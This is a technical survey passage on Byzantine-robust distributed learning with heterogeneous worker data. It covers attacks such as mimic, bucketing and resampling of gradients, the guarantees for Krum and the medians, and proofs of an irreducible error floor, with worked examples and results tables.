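Attackers can also exploit differences between workers without copying an honest one. Some send the honest mean plus a small bias that stays within the honest spread, and a wider spread hides a larger bias. The 2025 workshop paper *Stress-Testing Byzantine Defenses under Data Heterogeneity* recalibrated existing attacks to workers with different data and ran them against current defences, using several ways of dividing standard datasets. It found that heterogeneity gave the attackers more room to corrupt the model. A defence tested only against attacks tuned for identical data may therefore look safer than it is.

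Tests that combine several attacks support the same conclusion. *A Weighted Loss Approach to Robust Federated Learning under Data Heterogeneity* (Erbani, Ben Mokhtar and colleagues, 2025) included mimic among five attacks on a group of 17 workers. The paper proposes a defence that reweights each worker's examples so that all workers appear to hold the same mix of classes, but it also tests four robust rules without that defence. On MNIST with six attackers, the rules' accuracy, averaged over training and over all the attacks, was 86.1 per cent when the workers' data were fairly similar and 58.8 per cent when they were very different. Under the most damaging attack, accuracy was 73.6 and 29.5 per cent respectively. The other four attacks were label flipping, sign flipping and two that manipulate the honest mean, so these figures do not show how much of the loss mimic causes.

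*Byzantine-Robust Muon* (Malinovsky, Demidovich and Richtárik, 2026) also tests mimic, on a larger model. Muon is an optimiser that rescales the update of each weight matrix so that all its main directions receive steps of about the same length. The experiments trained ResNet-18, an image classifier with 11 million parameters, on CIFAR-10. Each worker's data came mostly from a few classes, and five of the 25 workers were Byzantine and copied a fixed honest worker. The workers used momentum, and the server averaged messages in random pairs before applying the aggregation rule. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over the ten classes and five runs. SGD is ordinary stochastic gradient descent.

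| Aggregation rule | SGD, no attack | SGD, mimic | Muon, no attack | Muon, mimic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 40.6 | 33.1 | 89.2 | 88.2 |
| Geometric median | 39.8 | 29.7 | 88.0 | 84.3 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 19.9 | 17.0 | 70.3 | 64.9 |
| Krum | 16.8 | 15.9 | 54.9 | 46.7 |
| Centred clipping | 18.2 | 14.6 | 76.3 | 73.2 |

Averaging again did best under mimic, with either optimiser. With SGD, it lost 7.5 points under mimic but only about one point under each of two attacks that send a negative multiple of the honest mean. This is because five messages that exactly reverse the mean only shorten the average to 0.6 of its honest length, whereas copies change its direction. With Muon, averaging lost only one point under mimic. Muon's equal steps may prevent the copied worker's direction from dominating the update, but the experiment did not test this.

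Accuracy averaged over classes understates the harm to some of them. With Muon and the geometric median, mimic lowered average accuracy from 88.0 to 84.3 per cent, but accuracy on the worst class fell from 72.4 to 59.2 per cent. An attack that gives too much weight to one worker's data will probably lower accuracy on the classes missing from that data.

The random pairs also protected the rules in the table. When the server aggregated the raw messages with Muon, the coordinate-wise median reached 29.9 per cent under mimic and the geometric median reached 78.1 per cent. Both reached about 85 per cent with nearest-neighbour mixing, which first replaces each message with the average of its nearest neighbours.

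These numbers should be read with caution for two reasons. First, the runs without attackers had 25 honest workers and the runs with mimic had 20. The training data was divided among the honest workers only, so each held more data in the attacked runs. Second, Malinovsky and colleagues copied a fixed honest worker, while the original procedure searches for one far from the mean. Accuracies under mimic from different papers are comparable only if the attackers choose their target in the same way.

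Averaging is not a defence, despite its good results, because attackers need not send copies. Malinovsky and colleagues also let attackers try four forged messages on the geometric median in each round and send the most damaging one. Under these messages, accuracy with averaging fell from 88.7 to 10.0 per cent, the level of guessing, while accuracy with the geometric median was 36.5 per cent.

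## Averaging gradients in random groups: bucketing and resampling, 2020 to 2022

Krum and the medians fail on workers with different data because they return one worker's gradient, or a value typical of the largest group of similar workers, and neglect the rest. One remedy is to average gradients first, so that each input to the aggregation rule represents several workers. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) proposed the first version in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Resampling*. They later simplified it, named it bucketing and changed the paper's title to match. The idea resembles the median of means, an older statistical estimator that splits a sample into groups, averages each group and takes the median of the averages.

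### The algorithm

The server chooses a group size s. In every round it draws a random permutation π of the n workers, cuts the shuffled list into m = ⌈n/s⌉ groups, and averages the gradients in each group:

$$y_i=\frac1s\sum_{k=s(i-1)+1}^{si} g_{\pi(k)}.$$

If s does not divide n, the last group is smaller. The server then applies any aggregation rule to $y_1,\dots,y_m$ instead of the original gradients. With s = 1 the procedure only shuffles the inputs.

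In the mimic example with ten workers, the server receives six values of +1 and four of −1, so the median is 1 in every round, although the honest mean is 0. With s = 2, the server forms five random pairs, and each pair averages −1, 0 or +1. Of the 945 ways to split ten workers into pairs, 900 give a median of 0, which equals the honest mean. In the other 45, every pair consists of two equal values and the median is still 1. The median is therefore correct in 20 rounds out of 21 on average.

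### Less spread between groups, more contamination

Karimireddy and colleagues' central lemma describes how grouping affects honest and Byzantine gradients. Here ρ² is the expected squared distance between the gradients of two different honest workers, and a group is clean if it contains no Byzantine worker.

Every honest worker is equally likely to fill any place in a clean group, so the expected average of a clean group is the honest mean. To find the spread, take two clean groups and match their members in s pairs. The difference between the two averages is 1/s times the sum of s differences between honest gradients. Each of these differences has expected squared length ρ². The products between them cancel on average, because swapping the two workers in a pair reverses the sign of their difference and is equally likely. This leaves

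$$\mathbb E\,\|y_i-y_j\|^2=\frac{1}{s^2}\cdot s\,\rho^2=\frac{\rho^2}{s}.$$

In the example with +1 and −1, ρ² is 2.29 for single workers and 1.14 for clean pairs.

Grouping also has a drawback, because a single attacker can give its group's average any value by sending s times the average it wants minus the sum of the other members' gradients. Each Byzantine worker belongs to one group, so up to f of the n/s groups are contaminated, and the Byzantine fraction can rise from f/n to fs/n. With n = 10, f = 2 and s = 2, the two attackers fall in different groups in eight rounds out of nine on average, which contaminates two of the five groups and raises the Byzantine fraction from 20 to 40 per cent. With s = 3 there would be four groups, and two contaminated groups would make up half of them, which no aggregation rule can withstand.

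Averaging in random groups can make the median less accurate. Suppose the honest values are again 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4 and 5, with mean 3, and both attackers send 100. The plain median is 3.5, a squared error of 0.25. If the server forms pairs and the attackers land in different ones, both contaminated averages exceed 50, and the median of the five averages is the largest of the three clean ones. Over all such pairings, this median has a mean of 3.79 and a mean squared error of 0.87. The plain median was already close because the honest values have no gap in the middle that a few false values could push it across, so the larger share of contaminated values after pairing did more harm than the averaging did good.

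The resampling version of 2020 had the same trade-off. The server copied each gradient s times, shuffled the sn copies and split them into n groups of s, so the rule received n averages instead of n/s. For n = 10 and s = 2, the copies from two attackers could enter four of the ten groups, again 40 per cent. Karimireddy and colleagues compared the two versions using the geometric median and 24 workers, three of them Byzantine, and training converged at almost the same speed under several attacks. They switched to bucketing because it gives the rule fewer vectors to process. Krum compares every pair of inputs, so halving their number cuts its computation to about a quarter. The server could also fill each group by drawing workers with replacement, but then an attacker's gradient could enter any number of groups.

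### Which rules become robust

To say when an aggregation rule F works, Karimireddy and colleagues require a bound on its expected error. If the fraction of Byzantine workers is at most some limit p, the rule must satisfy

$$\mathbb E\,\|F(g_1,\dots,g_n)-\bar g\|^2\le c\,\frac fn\,\rho^2,$$

where $\bar g$ is the honest mean and c is a constant. The expectation covers both the sampling noise and the server's random permutation. The rule must also work without knowing ρ², which excludes centred clipping, because its radius depends on ρ².

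The condition is demanding because the factor f/n requires the error to vanish when there are no attackers. Plain Krum and both medians violate it, as the example of eleven workers with −1 and +1 showed, because their squared error can be of order ρ² however few workers are Byzantine.

Bucketing supplies the missing factor through the choice of s. If a rule tolerates a contaminated fraction of up to p, the server can set s to about pn/f. The spread between clean groups is then

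$$\frac{\rho^2}{s}=\frac1p\cdot\frac fn\,\rho^2.$$

With one attacker among 100 workers and p = 0.2, the server can use groups of 20. At most one of the five groups is then contaminated, and the expected squared distance between the average gradients of two clean groups is a twentieth of that between the gradients of two honest workers. With no attackers, the group size s can equal the number of workers n, and every rule in this family becomes the plain average.

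The proof for the geometric median is short. Let C be the number of clean groups and D the number of contaminated ones. By definition the geometric median y* has a total distance to all the groups no larger than that of the honest mean. The triangle inequality turns this into

$$\|y^*-\bar g\|\le\frac{2}{C-D}\sum_{i\ \mathrm{clean}}\|y_i-\bar g\|.$$

The bound does not depend on the attackers' values, and it holds as long as clean groups outnumber contaminated ones, so the contaminated fraction must be below 1/2. If that fraction is 1/2 − ν, for some margin ν, the published constant is c = 1/(ν(1/2 − ν)). The last step of the proof appears to contain a small error, since it replaces 1/ν² with the smaller 1/ν. The argument as written supports only c = 1/(ν²(1/2 − ν)), which leaves the form of the guarantee unchanged.

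For the coordinate-wise median, Karimireddy and colleagues apply the same argument to each coordinate separately. The limit is again 1/2, but the guarantee is weaker. Its constant is d times larger, where d is the number of model parameters, because the proof bounds the spread of each coordinate by the spread of the whole vector.

Krum's limit is only 1/4. The lemma bounds the distance of a group fixed in advance, whereas Krum selects its group after the random draw. The selected group could be the most extreme of the m groups, so its expected squared distance can be larger by a factor of order m. Karimireddy and colleagues point out that the original analysis of Krum overlooked this. Their proof avoids the factor m by summing the distances from the selected group to its 3m/4 nearest groups. The sum controls the error only if the clean groups among these outnumber the contaminated ones by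 more than two to one, which holds whenever fewer than m/4 groups are contaminated. The constant is 4/(3ν(1/4 − ν)), where ν is now the margin below 1/4.

These constants are large. Krum's is at least 85 for any ν, so with one attacker among ten workers the bound on the squared error is more than eight times ρ². The theorem establishes how the error scales with f/n but is a poor guide to its size in practice. The dimension factor and the limit of 1/4 also seem to come from the proofs rather than the rules themselves. Allouah and colleagues later analysed the plain rules and obtained bounds that do not depend on d, both for the coordinate-wise median and for Krum with any f below n/2.

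### Accuracy with groups of two

Karimireddy and colleagues repeated their two MNIST tests on data split by digit, using bucketing with s = 2. One test had unbalanced digits and no attackers, and the other used the mimic attack. The table gives accuracy in per cent without and with bucketing.

| Aggregation rule | No attackers, plain | No attackers, s = 2 | Mimic, plain | Mimic, s = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
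| Average | 98.75 | 98.74 | 92.73 | 92.67 |
| Krum | 89.90 | 93.27 | 37.33 | 53.15 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 80.36 | 95.59 | 64.27 | 78.60 |
| Geometric median | 82.60 | 97.34 | 78.93 | 91.17 |
| Centred clipping | 98.78 | 98.75 | 91.53 | 92.56 |

Without attackers, both medians gained about 15 points, reaching 95.59 and 97.34 per cent. A model that recognised only the three most common digits could reach about 87 per cent, so these models must have learned some of the rare digits too. Krum gained only 3.4 points. Under the mimic attack, the geometric median came within 1.5 points of averaging, and its spread between runs fell from 9.27 points to 0.51. Krum gained almost 16 points and the coordinate-wise median 14, but both stayed well below averaging.

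The size of some gains is uncertain because the results for the plain rules differ between versions of the paper. The resampling version reported 82.97 per cent for plain Krum without attackers and 54.2 per cent for the plain coordinate-wise median under mimic. From those baselines, the improvements would be about 10 and 24 points.

The theorem does not cover Krum's result under the mimic attack, because five attackers among 25 workers can contaminate five of the 13 groups, or 38 per cent. That is within the medians' limit of 1/2 but above Krum's limit of 1/4. With groups of two, Krum's condition requires that fewer than one worker in eight be Byzantine.

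Krum always outputs one of its inputs, so the server can count how often Krum selects each worker. In a run with 20 workers, where the Byzantine workers trained on images with false labels, plain Krum chose a Byzantine worker almost every time. When gradients were averaged in groups of two or three, the selections spread more evenly over the workers.

A broader comparison used four rules and five attacks on 25 workers, again with five attackers. Bucketing improved almost every combination. Two of the attacks stay within the variation between honest gradients. One sends a small negative multiple of the honest mean, and the other, called A Little Is Enough, shifts the honest mean by a fraction of the standard deviation. Worker momentum alone was not enough against either attack, and bucketing helped further. In a test with 53 workers and centred clipping, larger groups sped up convergence,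 but pairs were already good enough. Pairs still worked when almost a quarter of the workers were Byzantine, a level at which nearly half of the pairs can be contaminated. Karimireddy and colleagues therefore recommended mild bucketing with s = 2.

### The objections of 2023

Allouah and colleagues raised two objections to bucketing in the paper that introduced nearest-neighbour mixing, a rival form of pre-aggregation.

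One limitation is that bucketing can fail to reduce variation in individual rounds. For any given permutation, there are gradients for which every group consists of identical vectors. The averages then vary exactly as much as the original gradients did, even if no worker is Byzantine. In the example with gradients of +1 and −1 averaged in pairs, this happens in one round out of 21 on average. Larger batches do not remove this randomness, because it comes from the server's shuffling and remains when every worker computes its exact gradient. Allouah and colleagues argue that such rounds give attackers their best opportunity.

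This is consistent with the guarantee, which covers only the average over permutations. Convergence theorems for training usually bound the average squared length of the gradient over many rounds, so an average bound on the aggregation error is enough for them. The server can also draw the permutation after the messages have arrived, so attackers cannot know in advance which rounds will get a bad one. The objection matters more to someone who needs every run, or every step, to be safe. On CIFAR-10, with two Byzantine workers among 17, Allouah and colleagues measured the error of the aggregate at each step, relative to the standard deviation of the honest messages. The error with bucketing was unstable and consistently larger than with their own method.

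Their other objection is that grouping can multiply the share of contaminated inputs by s, a drawback Karimireddy and colleagues had acknowledged. To keep contaminated groups from reaching a majority in the worst case, s can be at most n/(2f), rounded down. If more than a quarter of the workers are Byzantine, this limit is 1 and the server cannot group gradients. With 17 workers, the server can average gradients in pairs if four workers are Byzantine, but not if five are.

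The error bound for the geometric median shows roughly how much damage grouping can do near this limit. With C clean inputs and D contaminated ones, the error is at most 2C/(C − D) times the average distance of a clean input from the honest mean. With 17 workers and four attackers, the factor is 26/9, or about 2.9, without grouping. Averaging in pairs leaves five clean groups and four contaminated ones, which raises the factor to 10 but shrinks the distances only by a factor of about √2, so the bound more than doubles. With 100 workers, five attackers and groups of four, the factor rises from 2.1 to 2.7 but the distances halve, so the bound falls by more than a third.

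Allouah and colleagues ran this unfavourable case on MNIST, with 17 workers whose data differed greatly and four attackers. Each entry below gives the highest accuracy reached in 800 steps, in per cent and averaged over five runs, first for the plain rule and then with bucketing. In the column for the reversed mean, attackers send a negative multiple of the honest mean. A fifth attack, sign flipping, counts only towards the last column.

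| Aggregation rule | A Little Is Enough | Reversed mean | False labels | Mimic | Worst of five attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.2 → 44.8 | 10.3 → 36.1 | 12.8 → 56.2 | 86.8 → 94.9 | 10.2 → 36.1 |
| Geometric median | 92.0 → 39.8 | 65.6 → 44.7 | 93.9 → 96.2 | 96.9 → 97.7 | 57.9 → 39.8 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 68.7 → 55.9 | 19.5 → 42.8 | 33.3 → 70.2 | 64.0 → 94.4 | 19.5 → 42.8 |
| Trimmed mean | 76.2 → 55.9 | 70.0 → 42.8 | 36.9 → 70.2 | 89.8 → 94.4 | 27.5 → 42.8 |

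Bucketing improved every rule's accuracy against mimic and false labels. Against A Little Is Enough, it lowered the geometric median's accuracy by 52 points and also reduced the accuracy of both coordinate-wise rules. Those two rules have identical results with bucketing because trimming four values from each end of nine leaves only the median. Bucketing improved the worst-case accuracy of three rules, but no bucketed rule stayed above 43 per cent against all five attacks, while training without attackers reached 98 per cent. The table records the highest accuracy reached during each run, so the final models may have been worse.

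Besides using different numbers of attackers, the two papers set the strength of attacks differently. Allouah and colleagues tuned two attacks to the defence, while Karimireddy and colleagues fixed the strength of theirs in advance. This may partly explain why bucketing helped almost everywhere in one paper and often failed in the other. Bucketing also sometimes failed when only a small fraction of workers were attackers. On CIFAR-10, with two attackers among 17 workers and moderately different data, both medians with bucketing ended close to 10 per cent accuracy under the A Little Is Enough attack, which is no better than guessing.

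### Bucketing in 2025 and 2026

Bucketing is still used, mostly with gradients grouped in pairs and a modest share of attackers. Erbani and colleagues describe it as a common first step for reducing the variance of honest gradients, but repeat the objection that it does so only on average. They add that pre-aggregation in general works when the proportion of attackers is low but loses much of its effect when the proportion is high.

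Malinovsky and colleagues used the geometric median of random pairs as the fixed aggregation rule for every optimiser in their main comparison. They rely on the guarantees above only within the stated limits on corruption, group size and dimension. In most of their runs, five of the 25 workers were Byzantine, so contaminated pairs remained a minority. Some runs had eight, which is beyond the limit for pairs because, on average, about seven of the 13 groups then contain an attacker. With eight attackers sending a negative multiple of the honest mean, the Muon optimiser reached 90.1 per cent accuracy when the workers' data were similar, but 69.1 per cent when they were very different. The guarantee for the geometric median does not apply at that level of contamination, so these accuracies hold only for the attack tested.

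## A proof that some error always remains, 2020 to 2025

In the paper that introduced bucketing, Karimireddy and colleagues also prove that no method, including bucketing, can remove the damage entirely. Because the server cannot tell an attacker from an honest worker with unusual data, they can construct two situations in which it receives the same messages but the right answers differ, so whatever it returns is wrong in at least one.

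### Identical messages, different answers

Suppose n = 10, f = 2 and worker i has the loss $(x-a_i)^2/2$. For every model x the server sends, workers 1 and 2 reply with the gradient x − 8, as if their data had a = 8, while workers 3 to 10 reply with x, as if theirs had a = 0.

One possibility is that workers 1 to 8 are honest, while workers 9 and 10 are Byzantine and pretend to have a = 0. The honest solutions are 8, 8 and six zeros. Their mean is 2, so the honest loss is lowest at x = 2. The squared deviations from the mean are 36, 36 and six times 4. They add up to 96, so G² = 96/8 = 12.

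The other possibility is that workers 3 to 10 are honest, while workers 1 and 2 are Byzantine and pretend to have a = 8. All honest workers then have a = 0, so the honest loss is lowest at x = 0. Their gradients are identical, which satisfies any bound G², including 12.

The server receives the same ten numbers in both cases, so it ends with the same model. The honest gradient at x is x − 2 if workers 1 to 8 are honest and x if workers 3 to 10 are. At x = 1 the squared gradient is 1 in both cases, and any other x makes it larger in one of them. The server therefore cannot guarantee a squared gradient below 1, which is G²/12, and at x = 1 the honest loss is 0.5 above its minimum.

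More training does not help, because workers 1 and 2 return the gradient x − 8 at every model x the server sends. Larger batches do not help because the gradients are already exact, nor do past messages, because every worker behaves consistently from the first round. Even if the workers sent their whole loss functions, the attackers would send false ones of the same form.

Randomisation does not help either. If the server picks 0 or 2 by a fair coin toss, the expected squared gradient is 2 in both cases, twice as much as if it always picked 1. Because $(x-2)^2+x^2$ is at least 2 for every x, the two expected squared gradients add up to at least 2 however the server randomises, so at least one of them is at least 1.

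The attackers in this example follow the protocol correctly, but on data they have made up. The server could expose them only with outside information, such as its own trusted data or a known limit on how much honest workers differ. For instance, if it knew that G² was below 12, it could rule out the case in which workers 1 to 8 are honest.

The table shows where training stops in the example under the usual rules, and the squared honest gradient at that point.

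| Aggregation rule | Final x | Workers 1–8 honest | Workers 3–10 honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 1.6 | 0.16 | 2.56 |
| Krum, both medians, trimmed mean | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Best compromise | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Krum, the medians and the trimmed mean all return the value shared by the eight workers that agree, and their worst squared error is four times that of the compromise. Any rule with a finite robustness coefficient must also return that value. If workers 1 to 8 are the honest ones, the squared error is 4, or G²/3. This equals G² times the smallest possible coefficient, f/(n − 2f).

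A rule that always took the midpoint between the possible answers would be worse, because attackers could claim a = 8,000 and pull the model to 1,000. Centred clipping with a radius of 4 settles at x = 1 in the example, and would still do so if workers 1 and 2 claimed a = 8,000. But a server would not know to choose that radius.

### The general form

The same calculation works for any n and f. Suppose f workers send gradients that differ from everybody else's by a vector of length z. If these f workers are honest, so are n − 2f of the others, and the unusual workers make up a share p = f/(n − f) of the honest group. The honest mean then lies pz away from the common gradient, and the variance of the honest gradients is

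$$G^2=p(1-p)\,z^2=\frac{f(n-2f)}{(n-f)^2}\,z^2.$$

If the f unusual workers are Byzantine instead, the honest mean is the common gradient itself. The two candidate honest gradients are pz apart at every model, so at least one of them has length pz/2 or more. Its squared length is at least

$$\frac{p^2z^2}{4}=\frac{f^2}{4(n-f)^2}\,z^2=\frac{f}{4(n-2f)}\,G^2.$$

For ten workers, this floor is 0.03 G² with one attacker, 0.08 G² with two, 0.19 G² with three and 0.5 G² with four. When there are few attackers, it is close to (f/n)G²/4. With one attacker among 100 workers, it is only about G²/400, even though a single worker's gradient then lies about 10G from the others.

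For losses of the form $\mu(x-a)^2/2$, where μ is the curvature, the excess loss is the squared gradient divided by 2μ. The floor in the loss is therefore

$$\frac{f}{8\mu(n-2f)}\,G^2,$$

which gives 0.5 in the example. With μ = 0.1 and the same G², it is 5, because the workers' private solutions must then lie ten times as far apart to produce the same spread of gradients. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, proved this bound as a special case of one for (G,B)-dissimilarity, under which the floor is higher.

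### The theorem of Karimireddy and colleagues

The published theorem covers every optimisation algorithm. For any such algorithm there are n loss functions, at least n − f of them belonging to honest workers, that satisfy G-dissimilarity and are smooth and strongly convex with constant μ, and on which the algorithm's output $\hat x$ has

$$\mathbb E\,\|\nabla L_H(\hat x)\|^2\ge\Omega\!\left(\frac fn\,G^2\right),\qquad \mathbb E\,[L_H(\hat x)-\min L_H]\ge\Omega\!\left(\frac fn\,\frac{G^2}{\mu}\right).$$

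Ω means "at least a constant times". Neither bound depends on the number of rounds or gradients, and the expectation is over any random choices the algorithm makes. Strongly convex losses are the easiest kind to minimise, so the error floor does not come from the difficulty of minimising neural network losses.

Karimireddy and colleagues use a slightly different pair of situations. In the first, all n workers are honest; f of them have the loss $\mu x^2/2-G\sqrt{n/f}\,x$, and the rest have $\mu x^2/2$. In the second, the f unusual workers are Byzantine. The solution is $(G/\mu)\sqrt{f/n}$ in the first situation and 0 in the second, and the midpoint leaves a squared gradient of $(f/n)G^2/4$ in both. For n = 10, f = 2 and G² = 12 that is 0.6, less than the 1 found above, because two unusual workers are a smaller share of ten honest workers than of eight. The published constant for the loss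 is also 1/4, but multiplying μ/2 by the squared distance from the midpoint to either solution gives 1/8, which does not change the order of the bound.

In this version of the proof, the error can occur even when nobody is attacking the system. Chen and colleagues later analysed this kind of error, caused by unneeded robustness.

### A method that matches the floor

A lower bound could be too pessimistic or too optimistic, so Karimireddy and colleagues also proved what an actual method achieves. In this method the workers send momentum, and the server applies a rule that meets the error condition from the bucketing analysis with some constant c, such as the geometric median after bucketing. Let Δ be the excess of the honest loss at the starting point over its minimum, and let ℓ be the smoothness constant, meaning that the gradients at two models differ by at most ℓ times the distance between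 the models. After T rounds, the squared honest gradient, averaged over all the models visited, is at most of the order of

$$c\,\frac fn\,G^2\;+\;\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\ell\Delta}{T}\left(c\,\frac fn+\frac1n\right)}\;+\;\frac{\ell\Delta}{T}.$$

The first term is the error floor. It does not contain T, and apart from c it equals the lower bound.

The second term comes from sampling noise and falls as $1/\sqrt T$. The 1/n inside the bracket comes from averaging the noise over the workers, while c(f/n) is the error attackers can add by making their gradients look like ordinary noise. The third term is the usual error from starting away from a solution, which is present even with exact gradients. It falls fastest, as 1/T.

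The reason that only the first term stays lies in the momentum. With momentum parameter β, the proof bounds the expected squared distance between two honest messages, after a short initial phase, by

$$24(1-\beta)\,\sigma^2+12\,G^2.$$

The theorem uses smaller steps and a β closer to 1 for longer runs, so the noise part shrinks towards zero. The G² part does not depend on β, and the attackers can exploit it in every round.

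If f = 0, the first term vanishes and the bound becomes

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\ell\Delta}{Tn}}+\frac{\ell\Delta}{T}.$$

This is the rate of stochastic gradient descent without attackers. Once noise dominates, training with ten times as many workers takes a tenth as many rounds. Earlier guarantees for workers with different data, such as those of Data and Diggavi, did not reduce to this rate.

If G = 0, the first term vanishes too, and the remaining terms match the rate for worker momentum on identical data. The bound therefore includes a permanent error only if there are attackers and the honest workers' data differ. Even then, that error can disappear if all the honest workers' losses share a solution.

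The upper and lower bounds have the same order but different constants. In the proof, the upper bound's first term is 60c(f/n)G², and the lower bound's constant is 1/4, so they differ by a factor of 240c. For bucketed Krum, whose published c is at least 85, the factor is more than 20,000. Allouah and colleagues later proved a much tighter bound for gradient descent with exact gradients, where the permanent term is four times the robustness coefficient times G². With the smallest possible coefficient, that is 16 times the floor f/(4(n − 2f))·G².

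### Learning is as hard as agreeing on an average

In *Collaborative Learning in the Jungle (Decentralized, Byzantine, Heterogeneous, Asynchronous and Nonconvex Learning)*, El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2020) used the theory of distributed computing to derive a similar limit. Their main setting has no trusted server. Every machine keeps its own copy of the model and exchanges messages with the others, and messages may arrive arbitrarily late.

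They compare two tasks. In collaborative learning, the honest machines must end with nearly equal models at which the honest gradient is small. Heterogeneity is measured by K, the largest difference between two honest machines' exact gradients at the same model. An algorithm has quality C if the length of the final honest gradient is at most about CK. In averaging agreement, each machine starts with a vector, and the honest machines must end with nearly equal vectors. The distance between the mean of their final vectors and the mean of their starting vectors must be at most C times the largest distance between two honest starting vectors.

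El-Mhamdi and colleagues proved that learning and averaging are equivalent tasks, with the same C up to an arbitrarily small margin. To learn with an averaging algorithm, the machines run it on their gradients in every round, take a step, and run it again on their models to keep the copies from drifting apart. To average with a learning algorithm, machine j uses the loss $\|x-x_j\|^2$, where $x_j$ is its starting vector. The average of these losses is lowest at the mean of the starting vectors, so an algorithm that learns well also averages well, and any limit on averaging also limits learning.

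If messages arrive on time, no algorithm can have a C below f/(n − f), which is 1/4 for n = 10 and f = 2. In the earlier example, eight of the ten machines hold 0 and two hold 8. If the eight are the honest ones, their vectors have no spread, so the algorithm must return 0. It receives the same vectors if the two machines with 8 are honest and two of the others are not, so it returns 0 again. In that case the honest mean is 2 and K = 8, so the error is a quarter of K.

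The unavoidable error is larger when messages can be delayed, because an algorithm cannot wait for messages that may never come. With ten machines, two of them Byzantine, it may have to decide after eight messages. Suppose six of these are 0 and two are 8. If the two 8s are false and the missing machines hold 0, every honest machine holds 0 and the answer must be 0. But the algorithm would receive the same messages if two of the zeros were false and both missing machines held 8. Four of the eight honest machines would then hold 8, so their mean would be 4 and an answer of 0 would be wrong by half of K. In general, the limit with delayed messages is 2f/(n − f), and no algorithm works if a third or more of the machines are Byzantine. El-Mhamdi and colleagues note that these limits hold even with a trusted server.

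When stated in terms of G, the limit for messages that arrive on time matches the limit for robust rules. If f honest workers differ from the other honest workers by K, the general formula above turns f/(n − 2f) times G² into $(f/(n-f))^2K^2$. One extreme honest worker can make K large while G stays small, because K depends only on the two honest workers that differ most and G averages over all of them.

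El-Mhamdi and colleagues also gave two algorithms. The first averages the received vectors that lie closest together, and its C is within a factor of 1.5 of the best possible when there are many machines and few of them are Byzantine. Finding the closest group takes time that grows exponentially with the number of messages. The second uses a trimmed mean and tolerates any number of Byzantine machines below a third, but its C is larger, at $4f/\sqrt{n-f}$. The researchers acknowledge that filtering outliers may discard minorities whose data differ greatly.

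### The permanent error and the cost of reaching it

Karimireddy and colleagues proved a lower bound on the error that remains, but not on how many gradients a method needs to get close to it. Shi, Peng and colleagues (2025) addressed both in *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity*. They split the length of the final honest gradient into a Byzantine error, which remains however long training runs, and an optimisation error ε, which more gradients can make as small as desired.

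To define the floor, Karimireddy and colleagues let the algorithm use the best possible aggregation rule and then choose the worst loss functions. Shi and colleagues instead assume only that the rule has robustness coefficient κ, and choose the worst such rule. Their Byzantine error is at least of the order of $\sqrt\kappa\,G$, or κG² for the squared gradient. This is the best guarantee that κ alone can give, though a particular rule with that coefficient may do better. The bound also covers a narrower class of methods, in which workers send weighted sums of their gradients and the server updates the model from the aggregates. It does not cover RSA, where the workers send models.

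Their argument about the number of gradients is simplest for identical data. Suppose that the honest gradient at the starting point has length 2ε and the target is ε. Each worker averages K noisy gradients (K now being a count) before sending a message, so the variance of the honest messages is about σ²/K. A rule with coefficient κ may make a squared error of κσ²/K. As long as this is at least 4ε², the rule is allowed to return 0, and the model never moves. To escape, each worker needs more than about

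$$K=\frac{\kappa\sigma^2}{4\varepsilon^2}$$

gradients. For κ = 1/3, σ² = 16 and ε = 0.1, that is 133.

Adding workers does not reduce this number if the share of attackers stays the same, because the variance between honest messages does not depend on how many there are. With a perfect rule, 1,000 workers, 200 of them attackers, would need on the order of two gradients each, because the honest workers' noise would average out. Robust training therefore loses much of the benefit of cooperation.

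For losses that are not convex, the full lower bound on the number of gradients per worker is of the order of

$$\frac{\ell\Delta\,\kappa\sigma^2}{\varepsilon^4}+\frac{\ell\Delta\,\sigma^2}{(n-f)\,\varepsilon^4}+\frac{\ell\Delta}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

The first term comes from the imperfect aggregation rule, the second from the noise that remains even with a perfect rule, and the third would apply even without noise. Halving ε multiplies the first two by 16 and the third by 4. The heterogeneity G does not appear in the formula because it determines the error that remains after training, while κ and the noise determine how long training takes to reach that error.

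The momentum method of Karimireddy and colleagues already reached the Byzantine error in this setting, but its published guarantee requires additional gradients, including a term that grows with σ⁴. To remove the excess, Shi and colleagues designed a method they call Byrd-Nester. It reduces noise with larger batches and uses Nesterov's acceleration, in which the workers compute gradients at a point slightly beyond the current model, in the direction of its last move:

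$$y_t=x_t+\beta\,(x_t-x_{t-1}).$$

Without noise or attackers, acceleration reduces the number of steps for strongly convex losses from the order of the condition number, ℓ/μ, to the order of its square root, for example from 100 to 10. A second version restarts the method repeatedly and doubles the batch size each time, so it computes few gradients early on, when rough estimates are good enough. A third version handles non-convex losses by solving a series of strongly convex problems, and it matches the lower bound above up to logarithmic factors.

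For strongly convex losses, the gap between the upper and lower bounds has narrowed but not closed. An earlier method by Data and Diggavi guarantees a Byzantine error of order $(\ell/\mu)^2G$, while the restarted method guarantees $\sqrt{\kappa\,\ell/\mu}\;G$. With a condition number $\ell/\mu$ of 100, the factor in front of $G$ falls from 10,000 to $10\sqrt\kappa$, but the lower bound is $\sqrt\kappa$. The number of gradients needed to overcome noise also exceeds its lower bound by a factor of $(\ell/\mu)^{3/2}$, or 1,000 for the same condition number. Shi and colleagues call their bounds tight, but for strongly convex losses this is true only if the condition number is treated as a constant.

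## Cases in which honest workers share a solution and the floor disappears

The proof of the error floor uses honest workers whose losses are lowest at different models. In the example with ten workers, two honest workers had the solution 8 and six had 0, so their gradients disagreed at the model that was best for the eight overall. If all honest workers had the same solution, their gradients would all be zero at that solution. Karimireddy and colleagues studied this exception in the paper in which they proved the floor.

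### Gradients that vanish together

They replace G-dissimilarity with a bound that has no constant term. At every model x,

$$\frac{1}{n-f}\sum_{i\in H}\|\nabla L_i(x)-\nabla L_H(x)\|^2\le B^2\,\|\nabla L_H(x)\|^2.$$

This is (G,B)-dissimilarity with G = 0. Wherever the honest gradient is zero, the right side is zero, so every honest worker's gradient must be zero too. The condition rules out the troublesome case in the example, where the honest gradient was zero at x = 2 but the variance was 12. A server that knew the condition held could conclude that the two workers with the solution 8 were attackers.

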